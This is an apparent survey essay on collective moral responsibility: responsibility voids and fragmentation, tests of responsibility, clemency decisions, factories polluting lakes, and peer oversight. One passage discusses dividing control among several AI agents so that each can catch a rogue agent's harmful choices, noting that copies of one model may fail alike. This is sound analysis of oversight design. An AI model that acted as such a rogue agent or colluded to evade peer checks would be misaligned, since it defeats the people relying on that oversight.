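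They also reject voids, citing cases such as the Bhopal gas leak and Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, and warning that a void "would let culpable managers off the hook". This is not quite right, since a culpable manager is responsible by definition. A better argument is that a differently designed procedure might have given the same managers a safer option and made them responsible for not taking it.

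Fragmentation is often harmless. The chair of the hiring committee has a power that the other members lack, so it seems fair that the chair is responsible for more. When an outcome results from many scattered decisions, responsibility should probably reflect what each person did. Braham and van Hees worry more about companies, schools and departments, where people with the same role can be responsible for different things.

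One drawback is that it can be unclear who is more responsible. To compare Alice's supporter with Charlie's, we have to judge whether the new colleague's field matters more than their sex, and anyone who wants to avoid blame can dispute that judgement. Braham and van Hees raise the same difficulty about Charlie's supporter and the chair, but that comparison is easier because the chair is responsible for everything Charlie's supporter is responsible for, and more.

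Opacity can also come from not knowing who did what. For such cases, *Moral Responsibility and Mechanism Design* proposes rules that require people to release information, so that an authority can identify those responsible without an expensive search. Van Hees plans to apply these rules to environmental cases. They could also reveal how each member of the hiring committee voted, but they would not settle how much the new colleague's sex matters.

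Another drawback is that people with equal votes may be unequally responsible. Braham and van Hees suggest, as an ideal of fairness, that people with an equal opportunity to influence a decision should be equally responsible for it. They admit that this ideal is radical. Uniformity does not achieve it anyway, because it compares only those who are responsible for something. When one warden orders an evacuation, the play is uniform even though that warden is responsible for everything and the other two for nothing. Alice's and Charlie's supporters also voted differently, so it is hard to see why it would be unfair for them to be responsible for different features.

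### The Nader voters

Braham and van Hees also worry that responsibility can depart from a voter's values. Their example is the 2000 US presidential election, in which George W. Bush won Florida and New Hampshire although Al Gore and the Green Party's Ralph Nader together had a majority of the vote in both states. In the official count, published in the FEC's *2000 Presidential General Election Results*, Bush beat Gore by 537 votes in Florida, where Nader won 97,488, and by 7,211 in New Hampshire, where Nader won 22,198. Bush needed both states to become president.

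Bush's voters are responsible for every feature of the result: Bush's victory, Gore's defeat and Nader's defeat. Gore's voters are responsible only for Nader's defeat. Under the NESS test they were also a cause of Bush's victory, because they and Nader's voters could together have elected Nader. They are not responsible for it, because voting for Gore was the best way to avoid being a cause of it. Nader's voters are responsible for Bush's victory because they could have voted for Gore, which was a better way to avoid being a cause of it. They are like Alice's supporter in the version where it is known which rival could beat Ben.

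According to Braham and van Hees, most of Nader's voters were ideologically very far from Bush, so they were responsible for a result that went against their values. Voting for Gore would have avoided this, but would have made them responsible for Nader's defeat and kept them from expressing their political values with their vote.

The claim about their values is too strong for Florida. Herron and Lewis (2007), in *Did Ralph Nader Spoil Al Gore's Presidential Bid?*, used about three million ballots to estimate how Nader's supporters there would have voted if he had not run. They found that at least 40 per cent would have preferred Bush to Gore. Their 2006 draft, *Did Ralph Nader Spoil a Gore Presidency?*, compares votes in three other partisan races on the same ballots. About 18 per cent of Nader's voters chose the Democrat in all three, and about 15 per cent the Republican.

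Even so, if Nader's voters had split 60 to 40 in favour of Gore, Gore would have gained about 19,500 votes on Bush, far more than the 537 he needed. Nader's voters are therefore still a cause of Bush's victory. But those who preferred Bush to Gore did not face the conflict that Braham and van Hees describe, at least not in the same form.

For the rest, the conflict was real, but fragmentation does not seem to have caused it. Under a uniform mechanism, anyone responsible for part of an outcome is responsible for all of it. A Nader voter responsible for Bush's victory would then also be responsible for Nader's defeat, which is even further from that voter's values. The theorem contains no condition about values, so it does not show that giving up completeness would align responsibility with values. The conflict comes from having to choose one candidate when two are acceptable, and approval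 voting would let a Nader supporter vote for Gore as well.

### Must every feature count?

With ten candidates for a job, each possible appointment has 511 features, and almost all of them are arbitrary. Braham and van Hees accept that a void is no cause for concern if it involves only a feature like the new colleague's baldness. They reply that the proof does not require every feature, and leave it to others to find out which ones it does require.

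The proof uses only features of the form "*x* happened" and "*x* did not happen", which are 10 of the 511 features of an appointment with ten candidates. These features are hard to dismiss, because a rejected candidate may well want to know who was responsible for the rejection.

With three candidates, there are no other features. "A man gets the job" is the same set of outcomes as "Alice does not get the job", and "a social choice theorist gets the job" is the same set as "Charlie does not get the job". So someone who thinks sex and field are irrelevant to hiring still has to ask who was responsible for rejecting Alice and who for rejecting Charlie.

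The objection is stronger when only one feature matters morally. Suppose a board can choose among several production plans, and the only morally relevant feature is whether the river gets poisoned. The directors then cannot be responsible for different morally relevant features. There need be no void either, if every director has an option that is sure not to help cause the poisoning and believes there is some chance that any other option will. The theorem therefore has the least force in cases with one clear harm, which are the cases people usually have in mind when they worry about voids.

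### When regularity fails

Nearly every step of the proof uses the regularity assumption. Braham and van Hees concede in a footnote that it may be difficult to say exactly when this assumption holds. They also state it in only one direction, but the proof needs the converse too.

Part of the answer follows from their definition of a cause. If the others' choices leave a person able to decide whether the outcome has feature *A*, whatever that person does will be a cause of either *A* or "not *A*", never both. If a person were a cause only in situations like this, any option that raised their chance of causing *A* would lower their chance of causing "not *A*" by the same amount, so regularity would automatically hold in both directions. It can fail only because the NESS test also counts people as causes of overdetermined outcomes.

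It fails in the following case. Factory A can release dye or acid, and B and C can each release dye or nothing. Dye from any two factories kills the fish. Acid kills them too, unless dye from exactly one factory neutralises it. A thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that B and C will both release dye, and a 10 per cent chance that neither will.

| A's option | Chance of being a cause of the fish dying | Chance of being a cause of the fish surviving |
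|---|---|---|
| **Dye** | 90% | 10% |
| **Acid** | 10% | 0 |

Dye is the option most likely to be a cause of the deaths, because A's dye and one other factory's dye together are enough to kill the fish. If regularity held, dye would also be the option least likely to be a cause of their survival, but acid is less likely to be one. The example is contrived, and regularity holds in both directions for the hiring committee when members think all votes equally likely. But the theorem does not cover every mechanism and every set of beliefs. Where regularity fails, the proof fails too, although its conclusion may still be true.

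### Does it matter if the bad play is unlikely?

The theorem guarantees only that some play has a void or fragmentation. Nobody may expect that play, and it may never happen, so Braham and van Hees accept that the problem may be purely hypothetical. For example, given the wardens' beliefs, responsibility fragments only if one of them does something the other two were certain would not happen.

On the hiring committee, however, fragmentation is normal. The three members can vote in 27 ways. If they think all votes equally likely, responsibility fragments in 24 of these, all but the three unanimous votes, and none of the 27 leaves a void. Anyone who votes for a losing candidate is responsible for the rejection of the other losing candidate, but not of the one they voted for. Real committees are unanimous more often than they would be by chance, but every split vote on this committee fragments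 responsibility.

So for this committee, following Braham and van Hees's recommendation means accepting fragmentation, which is common but fairly mild, in order to exclude voids, which are rarer and more serious. A committee might reasonably accept the risk of a void in one vote out of a million if that were the only way to exclude fragmentation. The theorem does not help with such a choice, because it does not distinguish a mechanism with one bad play from a mechanism with many.

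### Void or mere fragmentation?

The theorem implies that any mechanism with at least three outcomes, no dictator and regular beliefs has a void or fragmentation in at least one play. It does not imply that an apparent void in a particular play is really fragmentation, or that a play cannot have both.

A small change to the hiring procedure produces both at once. Suppose there are only two members, and each names either Alice or Charlie. If they name the same person, that person gets the job. If they disagree, Ben gets it as a compromise. Each member thinks the other is equally likely to name either candidate. One names Alice and the other names Charlie, so Ben gets the job.

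The member who named Alice is responsible for the hiring of a social choice theorist, and the member who named Charlie is responsible for the hiring of a man. Ben is the only candidate who is both. Yet neither member is responsible for the choice of Ben, because naming the other candidate would have had the same one-in-two chance of being a cause of that choice. As in the case of the two friends who went to different meeting places, nobody is responsible for the combination, even though the members are responsible for its parts.

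If Ben then turns out to have faked his research, his appointment is a void, even if the members are responsible for its other features. If the harm is instead that the department still has no women, the member who named Charlie is responsible for it. So to tell a void from mere fragmentation, we have to specify the harm first and then ask whether anybody is responsible for it.

Some voids involve no fragmentation. The farm-policy committee that Duijf and Van De Putte describe can only adopt or reject the policy, so each decision has one feature and there is nothing to divide among the experts.

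## The clemency petition that either of two bodies can refuse

A prisoner on death row petitions for clemency. The prisoner will live only if the state's clemency board and governor both support the petition. Both refuse, and after the execution a DNA test shows that the prisoner was innocent. Jiang and Naumov, who treat the board as a single decision maker, use this case to show that making decisions in sequence does not always remove a responsibility void.

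| | Governor supports | Governor refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Board supports** | prisoner lives | prisoner dies |
| **Board refuses** | prisoner dies | prisoner dies |

This is the table for the two factories on the river with the outcomes swapped. Either factory could have saved the fish by itself, but neither the board nor the governor can save the prisoner alone, so neither is responsible for the death under the guarantee test.

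That remains true if only one of them refuses. Suppose the governor supports the petition and the board refuses it. The board's support would have saved the prisoner, but the board could not be sure of that when it decided, because the governor might have refused. So if the two decide at the same time, every execution is a responsibility void under the guarantee test.

Under the dominance test, the board and the governor are both responsible when both refuse. Refusing never saves the prisoner, while supporting the petition does if the other body also supports it. The probability test gives the same result. One refusal is enough to cause the execution, so a refusal is always a cause of it and has an avoidance potential of 0. Supporting the petition is never a cause and has an avoidance potential of 1. These numbers don't depend on what either body expected of the other. A board that was certain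 the governor would refuse is still responsible, like the sniper who knows that a second sniper is about to shoot.

Beliefs about the prisoner do matter if the harm is the death of an innocent person rather than the execution itself. A board with good grounds for being certain of the prisoner's guilt would have seen no chance of causing that harm, so it would not be responsible under the probability test. If the board had any doubt, supporting the petition was the better way to avoid that harm.

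### Letting the board decide first

In practice the board decides first, and the governor decides only if the board supports the petition. *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (Shi, 2023) introduced the case with a real petition from Barry Beach, who was serving 100 years in Montana for murder. The bad outcome there was that he stayed in prison. The results below return to the death penalty version of the case.

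| What happens | Guarantee test | Dominance and probability tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Board refuses** | void | board responsible |
| **Board supports, governor refuses** | governor responsible | governor responsible |

Having the board decide first removes the void only if the board supports the petition, because the governor can then save the prisoner for certain. If the board refuses, the governor has nothing left to decide, and the board can still argue that the governor might have refused anyway. If the governor decides first, the same problem arises with their roles swapped.

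Deciding in turn does more to make someone responsible when the last person can always put right what the others did. Jiang and Naumov describe a dance team of one woman and two men that must send a woman and a man to an opening ceremony in matching colours. All three choose their costumes without consulting one another, and the colours don't match. If the woman chooses last, she can always match one of the men, so she alone is responsible if the team fails. A governor who decides last cannot grant clemency once the board has refused it.

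A governor who never gets to decide is not responsible under any of the three tests, even if he had privately planned to refuse. Shi thinks this is correct, because blaming him for the plan would mean punishing a thoughtcrime, and criminal law usually requires a guilty act.

### Seeing to it that the prisoner dies

The board's plea sounds weak partly because its act made the death certain. Logicians have a separate notion for this, in which a person *sees to* an outcome if their act guarantees it, whatever the others do, and the outcome was not already inevitable. Because of the second condition, nobody is responsible for the fact that 1 + 1 = 2. When the board and the governor refuse at the same time, each sees to it that the prisoner dies.

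Decisions made in turn need a more careful definition. Under Shi's, the person must have been able to guarantee the outcome at the start and at every later point on the path, and must also have made the choice that ruled out the last alternative. Shi explains the first requirement with a doctor who leaves a dying patient unattended for six days and gives a certain cure on the seventh. The treatment ruled out the last chance of death, but the patient might have died at any time before it, so the doctor deserves no credit for seeing to the recovery.

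By this definition, a board that decides first and refuses the petition is responsible for seeing to the death, and so is a governor who refuses it after the board has supported it.

The guarantee test concerns whether a person could have ensured the opposite outcome, and seeing to it concerns whether they ensured the actual one, but neither covers every case.

| | Responsible under the guarantee test | Responsible for seeing to it |
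|---|---|---|
| **Both factories discharge waste** | both | nobody |
| **Board and governor refuse at the same time** | nobody | both |
| **Three directors vote unanimously to release waste** | nobody | nobody |

No director counts as responsible in either column because two votes were enough, so no single vote could stop the release or ensure it. Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023), in *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, make the same point with three men who push a car off a cliff when two could have done it. They add a third notion, contributive responsibility, which is essentially the NESS test, and prove that it leaves a void only when the outcome was inevitable. But this notion covers only the causal part of the probability test and does not require that the person had a better option.

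Shi proves that when only two people act, in turn and seeing each other's choices, at least one of them is always responsible, either under the guarantee test or for seeing to the outcome, unless the outcome was inevitable. One of them made the choice that settled the outcome. If that person is not responsible for seeing to it, there was a point on the path from which they could not guarantee it. In a finite game between two people, whenever one cannot guarantee an outcome, the other can guarantee that it doesn't happen. So the other person could have prevented the outcome and is responsible under the guarantee test.

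A third decision maker can bring the void back. Montana's legislature became one in December 2014, when a member of its House of Representatives introduced a bill to let the governor grant clemency whatever the board decided. Suppose the legislature had rejected the bill and the board had then refused Beach's petition. The board would not have been responsible for seeing to it that he stayed in prison, because at the start the legislature could have taken away the board's veto. Nobody else would have been responsible in either sense, although Shi adds that the legislature could have been responsible for the void itself.

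This is an odd way for a board to escape responsibility. Its refusal would have had the same effect as if nobody had proposed the bill. The board would still be responsible under the dominance and probability tests.

### Who can force what

Naumov and Tao ask which procedures never leave a void under the guarantee test. They consider decisions with two outcomes, yes and no, and work backwards through the tree to find who can force which outcome from each point. The following table shows the result for the missile launch, which requires the President to give an order and two officers to turn their keys.

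| Point in the tree | Who can force a launch | Who can force no launch |
|---|---|---|
| **The President decides whether to order a launch** | nobody | the President and both officers |
| **The officers decide whether to turn their keys** | nobody | both officers |

All three are therefore responsible for a launch, and nobody is responsible if there isn't one. This includes the case where the President gives the order, one officer turns a key and the other refuses. The officer who refused is not responsible for the failure, because the one who turned the key might have refused too.

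Naumov and Tao call a mechanism *gap-free* if at least one person is responsible at every endpoint. The missile rule is not gap-free, but its voids all occur when the missile is not launched. Its designers might accept that if they feared an unauthorised launch more than a failed one.

Naumov and Tao give an example with no responsibility gap, in which a university dean can approve a proposal, reject it or leave it to a committee of three, which decides by majority on paper ballots. Under the guarantee test, no committee member is ever responsible, because none of them can force either result. But the dean could have forced either result at the start, and so is responsible for whatever the committee decides, despite having delegated the decision.

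In Naumov and Tao's terms, the dean is a *dictator* at the first point of the tree, someone who can force either a yes or a no from there. A mechanism is an *elected dictatorship* if every path from the start to an endpoint passes through a point with a dictator. Different paths may have different dictators, and no election is required. This condition is weaker than the dictatorship in Braham and van Hees's fragmentation theorem, where one person has complete power from the start.

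### Why a procedure without voids needs a dictator

The theorem is that, with two outcomes and perfect information,

gap-free ⇔ elected dictatorship.

Perfect information means that people know every earlier choice, though several of them may still choose at the same moment.

One direction is easy to prove. If a path passes through a point where one person is a dictator, that person could have forced the opposite outcome and so is responsible.

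For the other direction, suppose some path has no dictator. If nobody on the path could ever force an outcome, its endpoint is a void. Otherwise, there is a first point at which somebody could. Say Dana can force a no there. She is not a dictator, so she cannot also force a yes.

Suppose that at each step Dana chooses an action that keeps her able to force a no. Since she cannot force a yes, the others can always choose so that she still cannot force one at the next point. Play can continue this way until it ends in a no. Dana could not have forced a yes at any point along the way. Nobody else could have either, because Dana could force a no at each of those points, and two people cannot be able to force opposite outcomes from the same point. Before Dana's first point, nobody could force either outcome. The final no is therefore a void, and the mechanism is not gap-free.

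The theorem shows why announcing votes aloud does not help the three directors. If the first two disagree, the third becomes a dictator and is responsible for the result. If the first two both vote to release the waste, the matter is settled without anyone having been a dictator. The second director could have voted no, but the third might then have voted yes, and the waste would still have been released.

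It also shows that Montana would have to give up a safeguard against corruption and favouritism by governors, which is why states have clemency boards, to remove its void. The 2014 bill would have made the governor a dictator in Naumov and Tao's sense, and so responsible for every refusal. According to Shi, the House approved the bill in January 2015, and the governor granted Beach clemency that November.

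The theorem fails with three outcomes. Suppose a clerk strikes one of three candidates off a list and a manager then appoints one of the other two. The clerk could have struck off whoever gets the job, and so is responsible for the appointment. There is no void, although neither the clerk nor the manager can ever choose freely among all three. Naumov and Tao give a different example with a third outcome, "Maybe".

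### Drawing straws

Having a winning move is not enough to make someone responsible if they don't know everything that has already happened. Naumov and Tao's example is the drawing of straws, which settled a tied election for a seat on Northumberland County Council in England in 2017. In their version, Alice holds a short straw and a long one, and Bob picks one without being able to tell which is which. One of his two choices is sure to win. The definition for perfect information, applied literally, makes Bob a dictator and responsible if he loses.

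That is plainly wrong, since Bob could not know which straw to pick. Naumov and Tao therefore require that the person knew how to force the opposite outcome, which roughly means that the same action has to work in all the situations the person cannot tell apart. Neither straw wins in both of Bob's situations, and Alice cannot control his choice, so nobody is responsible for the result. The same kind of void occurs when two friends go to different meeting places. In a tied election, the void may even be an advantage, because neither candidate can accuse anyone of choosing the winner.

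Suppose Bob has a third option, conceding the seat to Alice. If he draws a straw and wins, he is responsible for winning, because he knew he could lose by conceding. If he draws and loses, there is still a responsibility void, because he could have forced a win but didn't know how.

This example explains why gap-free mechanisms and elected dictatorships no longer match exactly. Naumov and Tao prove that a mechanism is gap-free if every path has somebody who at some point knows how to force either outcome. They also prove that in every gap-free mechanism, each path has somebody who knows how to force one outcome and has some way of forcing the other, perhaps without knowing it. The straws with an option to concede meet the second condition but still leave a void. Another of their examples is gap-free but doesn't meet the first condition.

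Hidden information also undermines Shi's result about two people. When Bob loses the original draw, his pick determines the outcome, but he had no way to guarantee a loss beforehand. He is therefore not responsible for seeing to it, and nobody is responsible under the guarantee test.

### The price of having only one person to blame

Elected dictatorships also appear in the theorem about diffusion of responsibility. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* shows that if people act one at a time with perfect information, any procedure that never diffuses responsibility must be an elected dictatorship. With only two people, one of them must be a dictator from the start. This is because they are in effect racing to be the first to reach a point where they can decide alone, and one of them can always make sure of winning a finite race of this kind.

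The converse is false. Under the US Constitution, Congress can reject a bill outright, or pass it and override the President's veto. If we treat Congress as a single person, it is a dictator from the start, and there are no voids. But if Congress passes a bill, the President vetoes it and Congress fails to override the veto, both are responsible for the bill's failure, because either could have made it law.

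Together, the two theorems imply that when people take turns deciding between two outcomes with perfect information, a procedure that avoids diffusion also avoids voids, so exactly one person is always responsible. This does not extend to secret ballots, where a majority vote among three or more people avoids diffusion only because nobody is ever responsible for the result.

Ten of Britain's thirteen American colonies had both problems. A bill there needed the approval of the assembly, the governor and the King. If it became law, all three were responsible, because each could have stopped it. If the governor vetoed it, nobody was responsible under the guarantee test, because the King might have vetoed it anyway.

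### Could have done otherwise, or could have guaranteed otherwise?

All these results depend on reading "could have done otherwise" as "could have guaranteed otherwise". This reading has some merit, because the clemency board could have supported the petition but could not have spared the prisoner without the governor's signature. Unlike the probability test, the guarantee test also does not require an investigator to work out what each person expected of the others.

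The guarantee test also gives a plausible answer in a well-known example. A man sees a child drowning and decides not to help. He doesn't know that sharks near the shore would have killed him before he reached the child. Sartorio (2004), in *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It*, thinks he is responsible for not trying to save the child, but not for the child's death. The test gives that result because nothing he could have done would have prevented the death.

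Whittle (2017), in *Responsibility in Context*, replaces the sharks with a single old, lazy shark that has just eaten a big dinner. There is only a slim chance that it would have attacked, so the man would probably have saved the child if he had tried. Whittle finds it plausible that the man is now responsible for the death. If the table includes the shark's possible attack, he is not responsible under the guarantee test. Almost any rescue might fail, so the test excuses nearly everyone who refuses to help.

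A defender of the test could leave remote risks like the lazy shark out of the table, but somebody would then have to judge which risks are remote, and the test would lose much of its advantage over one that uses probabilities. In Beach's case, the possibility that the governor would not sign would have been a very poor excuse for the board's refusal. Before Beach's lawyer filed the petition, the governor had already expressed support for clemency, and the board had made clear that it intended to refuse.

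Parker and colleagues use a weaker reading, under which a person is responsible if they could have prevented the outcome given what the others actually did. So a board that refuses a petition the governor supports is responsible. If both refuse, however, neither is responsible, because neither could have saved the prisoner by supporting the petition alone.

Sartorio explains what is wrong with this using an example with the same structure as the clemency case. Two workers in separate rooms of a chemical plant must press their buttons at the same moment to prevent an explosion. They have no time to contact each other, and each independently decides to keep reading a magazine. If each worker's failure excused the other, nobody would be responsible for an explosion that happened because both behaved badly. Sartorio concludes that both are responsible.

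In a second version, a machine is supposed to press the other button, but that button sticks. Sartorio thinks the remaining worker is then responsible only for not trying, as with the sharks. This is a problem for the dominance and probability tests. If the table includes the possibility that the other button works, pressing was the better option, and the worker is responsible for the explosion under both tests.

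Sartorio also denies that either worker's failure *caused* the explosion in the first version, but under the NESS test each failure was a cause because it was enough for the explosion by itself. Sartorio (2023) returned to cases where people make a difference only together, without coordinating. She still found them clearly responsible, though it is hard to explain this by what each of them caused.

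One can keep the strict test but apply it to groups. In *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021), a group is responsible if at some point it had the power to prevent the outcome, given what it knew. The board and the governor together had that power. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) describes how to divide a group's responsibility among its members using the Shapley value, a formula that credits each member with the average difference they make by joining when the group forms in random order. The board and the governor would each get half.

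This works less well for the missiles. If the President orders no retaliation, only the President and both officers together could have guaranteed a strike, so the same calculation would give each officer a third of the responsibility, although neither had anything to decide.

It may be better to choose more carefully what goes into the table. Facts that nobody in the case controls, such as a stuck button or a beach full of sharks, can be held fixed, so that a hopeless rescue counts as hopeless. A lazy shark can stay in the table as a risk. The choices of the people whose responsibility is in question have to stay open, because otherwise each could use the other's refusal as an excuse. With such tables, the dominance test gives Sartorio's verdicts on both versions of the chemical plant and Whittle's on the lazy shark.

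Whittle would ask why it matters whether a person or a machine blocks the rescue. Sartorio's argument about two wrongs gives a reason, because a stuck button has done nothing wrong and nobody needs to hold it responsible. *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games* includes a related principle, "No Unfounded Distrust", under which a person who cannot know that acting is useless is fully responsible for acting.

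The hardest case for this approach is a governor who has publicly sworn never to sign. The board is still responsible for the death if it refuses, even though its support would almost certainly have been futile. Some people will think such a board is responsible only for not trying, like the man on the beach. But if the governor's vow excuses the board, then a similar vow by the board would excuse the governor, and the two could create a void by announcing their refusals in advance.

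## Three factories, three lakes and the redesign of control

Montana's clemency bill was meant to close a responsibility void by moving power from one body to another. Sarah Mohsen and Pavel Naumov ask when, in general, such a move can work. Their main example, in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (August 2026), has three factories and three lakes. Factory 1 stands between lakes A and B, Factory 2 between B and C, and Factory 3 between C and A. Each factory has to dump one load of waste in one of its two lakes. The fish in a lake can survive one load but not two, and the harm occurs if the fish in any lake die.

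The arrangement is like a triangle with a lake at each corner and a factory on each side. Each factory sends its load either clockwise or anticlockwise. If all three send it the same way, every lake gets one load and the fish live. In the other six of the eight combinations, one lake gets two loads. The factories face the same problem as Ruth and Paul, the friends who went to different meeting places, except that three parties have to coordinate instead of two.

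If all three factories choose at once, there is a void under all three tests whenever fish die. No factory can guarantee the fish's survival, because the other two may choose different directions. Each direction is safe only if both other factories choose it too, so neither option dominates the other.

For the probability test, suppose each factory treats the others' choices as coin tosses. Any two loads that go in opposite directions are enough to kill fish. When fish die, each factory's load has gone the opposite way from at least one other, so each factory's choice is a NESS cause. A factory avoids being a cause only if both others choose the same direction as it does. Each option therefore has an avoidance potential of 1/4, so no factory had a better one.

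The void depends on counting all three lakes together. Suppose Factories 1 and 2 both use Lake B. Either could have saved the fish there by using its other lake, so both are responsible for the deaths in Lake B. Mohsen and Naumov set this harm aside because each factory would only have moved the danger to another lake. That seems right for an agency that looks after all three lakes, but someone who fishes in Lake B might disagree and blame both companies.

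### Choosing in turn

Now let the factories choose in the order 1, 2, 3, each knowing the earlier choices.

| Factories 1 and 2 | Factory 3 | Guarantee test | Dominance and probability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Same direction** | goes the other way | Factory 3 responsible | Factory 3 responsible |
| **Opposite directions** | goes either way | void | Factory 2 responsible |

If the first two factories agree, Factory 3 can save the fish by joining them. If they disagree, the fish will die whatever Factory 3 then chooses, so four of the six fatal outcomes are still voids under the guarantee test.

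Factory 2 escapes responsibility in those four cases because agreeing with Factory 1 would not have guaranteed the fish's safety. But it would have given them a chance, which is enough to make Factory 2 responsible under the dominance test. Factory 2 is also responsible under the probability test if it thought Factory 3 might have cooperated. Mohsen and Naumov leave the dominance test out of their model because they think it makes sense only when everyone acts once and at the same time. One can still extend it to choices made in turn, as here, by taking the earlier choices as given and comparing a factory's two options across everything the later factories might do.

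### Changing who controls the factories

Suppose Amber takes over Factories 1 and 2, and Green owns Factory 3. The same four outcomes are voids under the guarantee test. Amber can send its two loads in opposite directions, which kills fish whatever Green does, and not be responsible under this test, because Green might have killed them anyway if Amber had behaved well. This is a bad result for the guarantee test, since Amber needed no help. Amber is responsible under the other two tests, and also for seeing to the deaths.

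Suppose instead that Pink owns Factory 1 and Purple owns Factories 2 and 3. Purple can wait to see where Pink sends its load, then send both of its own loads the same way. Purple has this plan available from the start, so it is responsible whenever fish die, and there is no void. Unlike Amber, which also owns two factories, Purple owns the last two.

The drawback is that Purple can now save the fish or kill them whatever Pink does. Pink still picks a direction, but its choice no longer affects whether any fish die.

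In *Responsible Mechanism Design*, Naumov (2026) proposes making this kind of redesign a field of study. Economists have traditionally designed mechanisms for efficiency, fairness or socially desirable behaviour, and Naumov wants to design them for individual accountability.

### More than one responsible agent

One company with complete control leaves nobody to catch its mistakes. Mohsen and Naumov therefore consider a larger complex in which Factories 4, 5 and 6 stand on the same pairs of lakes as Factories 1, 2 and 3. Four factories can now use each lake, and its fish die only if all four do. The factories dump in order from 1 to 6. At first, a single AI agent chooses the lake for every factory. It can always spread the loads evenly, so it is responsible for any fish deaths.

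Because AI agents can be unreliable, the owner divides the work among three of them. One controls Factories 1 and 4, one controls 2 and 5, and one controls 3 and 6. Fish can then die only if two of the first three loads go into the same lake and both later factories that can reach that lake also use it. Different agents control those two later factories, and either agent could have sent its load elsewhere, so both are responsible whenever fish die.

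A mechanism has **peer k-oversight** if every harmful outcome has at least *k* agents responsible for it under the guarantee test. One-oversight means only that no harm leaves a responsibility void. Two-oversight also protects against one rogue agent, because a second agent always has a chance to stop the harm. The rule for launching Minuteman missiles gives three-oversight of launches, since the President and both officers can each prevent a launch. Mohsen and Naumov compare the idea to separation of duty in information security, which requires different people to carry out the crucial steps of a process.

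Two agents are enough for two-oversight here. If one controls the first three factories and the other controls the last three, either can protect every lake by spreading its three loads evenly. Mohsen and Naumov prove more generally that if some division of control achieves *k*-oversight, then a division among just *k* agents can achieve it too.

The proof numbers each point in the decision process by the fewest mistakes that could lead from there to the harm. A mistake is a choice that brings the harm one step closer when another choice would not have. Points where the harm is inevitable get 0. The designer then gives agent 1 control of every point numbered 1, agent 2 every point numbered 2, and so on up to *k*.

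This works because no single choice lowers the number by more than one. If the process starts at *k* or higher, it must pass through every level on the way down to the harm. Each agent controls one level and can always refuse to make the mistake there, so each could have prevented the harm from the start. If the starting number is below *k*, no division of control can give *k*-oversight. For the three factories the starting number is 1, because one wrong choice by Factory 2 is enough to ensure that some fish die.

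For the six factories it is 3, so the owner could do better with the same three agents, though Mohsen and Naumov do not point this out. One agent could control Factories 1 and 6, another 2 and 4, and the third 3 and 5. The agent with Factories 1 and 6 can send load 1 to Lake A, which protects Lake B. It can then protect Lakes A and C by sending load 6 to whichever of them did not receive load 3. The other two agents can protect all three lakes in the same way, so all three agents are responsible for every death.

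In general, though, the construction assigns agents decision points rather than factories, so which agent controls a factory can depend on what has already happened. That is easy to arrange for software but hard for companies that own the factories.

Peer oversight also takes into account the number of agents but not whether they fail independently. Three copies of one AI model may all make the same mistake, in which case having three responsible agents instead of one does not protect the fish any better.

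It is also deliberate diffusion of responsibility, which Jiang and Naumov treat as a defect because each responsible party may leave it to the others to act. The theorem cannot show whether two overseers will catch each other's mistakes or wait for each other, because that depends on how they behave.

### Responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible

A different approach adds further kinds of responsibility without changing who controls what. Shi introduced the idea of higher-order responsibility, and Jiang and Naumov (2025) develop it in *Higher-Order Responsibility* for people who each act once, in turn. A person is second-order responsible for a harm if nobody is responsible for it under the guarantee test, but this person could have guaranteed that somebody would be responsible if the harm happened.

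Their everyday example is a conference paper that nobody reviews. If the chair assigned it to a reviewer, the reviewer is responsible. If the chair never assigned it, the chair is second-order responsible. If the chair fell ill and nobody appointed a replacement, there is a void at the second order too.

When Factories 1 and 2 send their loads in opposite directions, Factory 2 is second-order responsible. If it had sent its load the same way as Factory 1, Factory 3 could have saved the fish and would have been responsible for any deaths. A clemency board that refuses a petition before it reaches the governor is second-order responsible for the same reason.

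Jiang and Naumov prove that in a group of *n* people, somebody is always responsible at order *n* or lower for any harm that the group could have avoided. Their proof compares the actual choices with any sequence of choices that would have avoided the harm. Working backwards, they show that if the two still matched when *m* people had yet to choose, somebody is responsible at order *m* or lower. The result follows because the two always match before anyone has chosen, when *m* equals *n*.

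Sometimes the highest order of responsibility is needed. Suppose three factories on one river each have 20 kilograms of waste, and 15 kilograms is enough to kill the fish. They decide whether to dump it in the order A, B, C, and A dumps its waste. A is not responsible under the guarantee test, because B or C might have dumped theirs anyway. A is not second-order responsible either, because if it had not dumped its waste, B could still have killed the fish without being responsible under the guarantee test. A is only third-order responsible.

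Higher-order responsibility is a very indirect basis for blaming a factory that put enough poison in a river to kill everything in it. Under the dominance test, A is responsible for the dead fish. It is also responsible under the probability test if it saw any chance that B and C would hold back. Higher-order responsibility seems more useful for identifying the person who broke a chain of accountability, like the chair who never assigned the paper.

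Second-order responsibility also has an advantage over blaming groups. If A holds back and then B and C both dump their waste, the smallest group that could have saved the fish is B and C together. Each can blame the other, but only B is second-order responsible.

The theorem does not extend to simultaneous choices. If the factories on the three lakes all choose at once, every fatal outcome is a responsibility void, and no factory can guarantee that a void won't occur, so nobody is responsible at any order.

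### How hard it is to check a mechanism

Shi showed that a computer can check a decision tree for voids in polynomial time, so the time doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the tree. Mohsen and Naumov's algorithm for dividing control also runs in polynomial time in the size of the graph it starts from. But the tree itself can grow exponentially with the number of factories. With 30 factories and two options each, it has more than a billion endpoints.

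People usually write down a rule rather than a tree, so Jiang and Naumov study mechanisms in which a logical formula, such as "not both A and B", defines the acceptable combinations of choices. The formula can be far shorter than the table it replaces, but it is much harder to check.

| What one wants to check | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| **No diffusion of responsibility** | Π₂-complete |
| **No voids** | Π₃-complete |
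| **Neither voids nor diffusion** | Π₂-complete |
| **No voids once responsibility up to order *d* counts** | Π₂d₊₁-complete |

The number after Π counts the alternating "for all" and "there is" phrases in the statement to check. The statement that a mechanism has no voids contains three: *for all* harmful combinations of choices, *there is* a person with an option that would have avoided the harm *for all* later choices. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any other problem of that form. No method can solve all such problems quickly unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

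Oddly, checking for voids and diffusion together is easier than checking for voids alone. Once someone can guarantee that no harm will occur, that person will be responsible if it does. Avoiding diffusion then requires that nobody who acts later can affect the outcome, so that is all one has to check.

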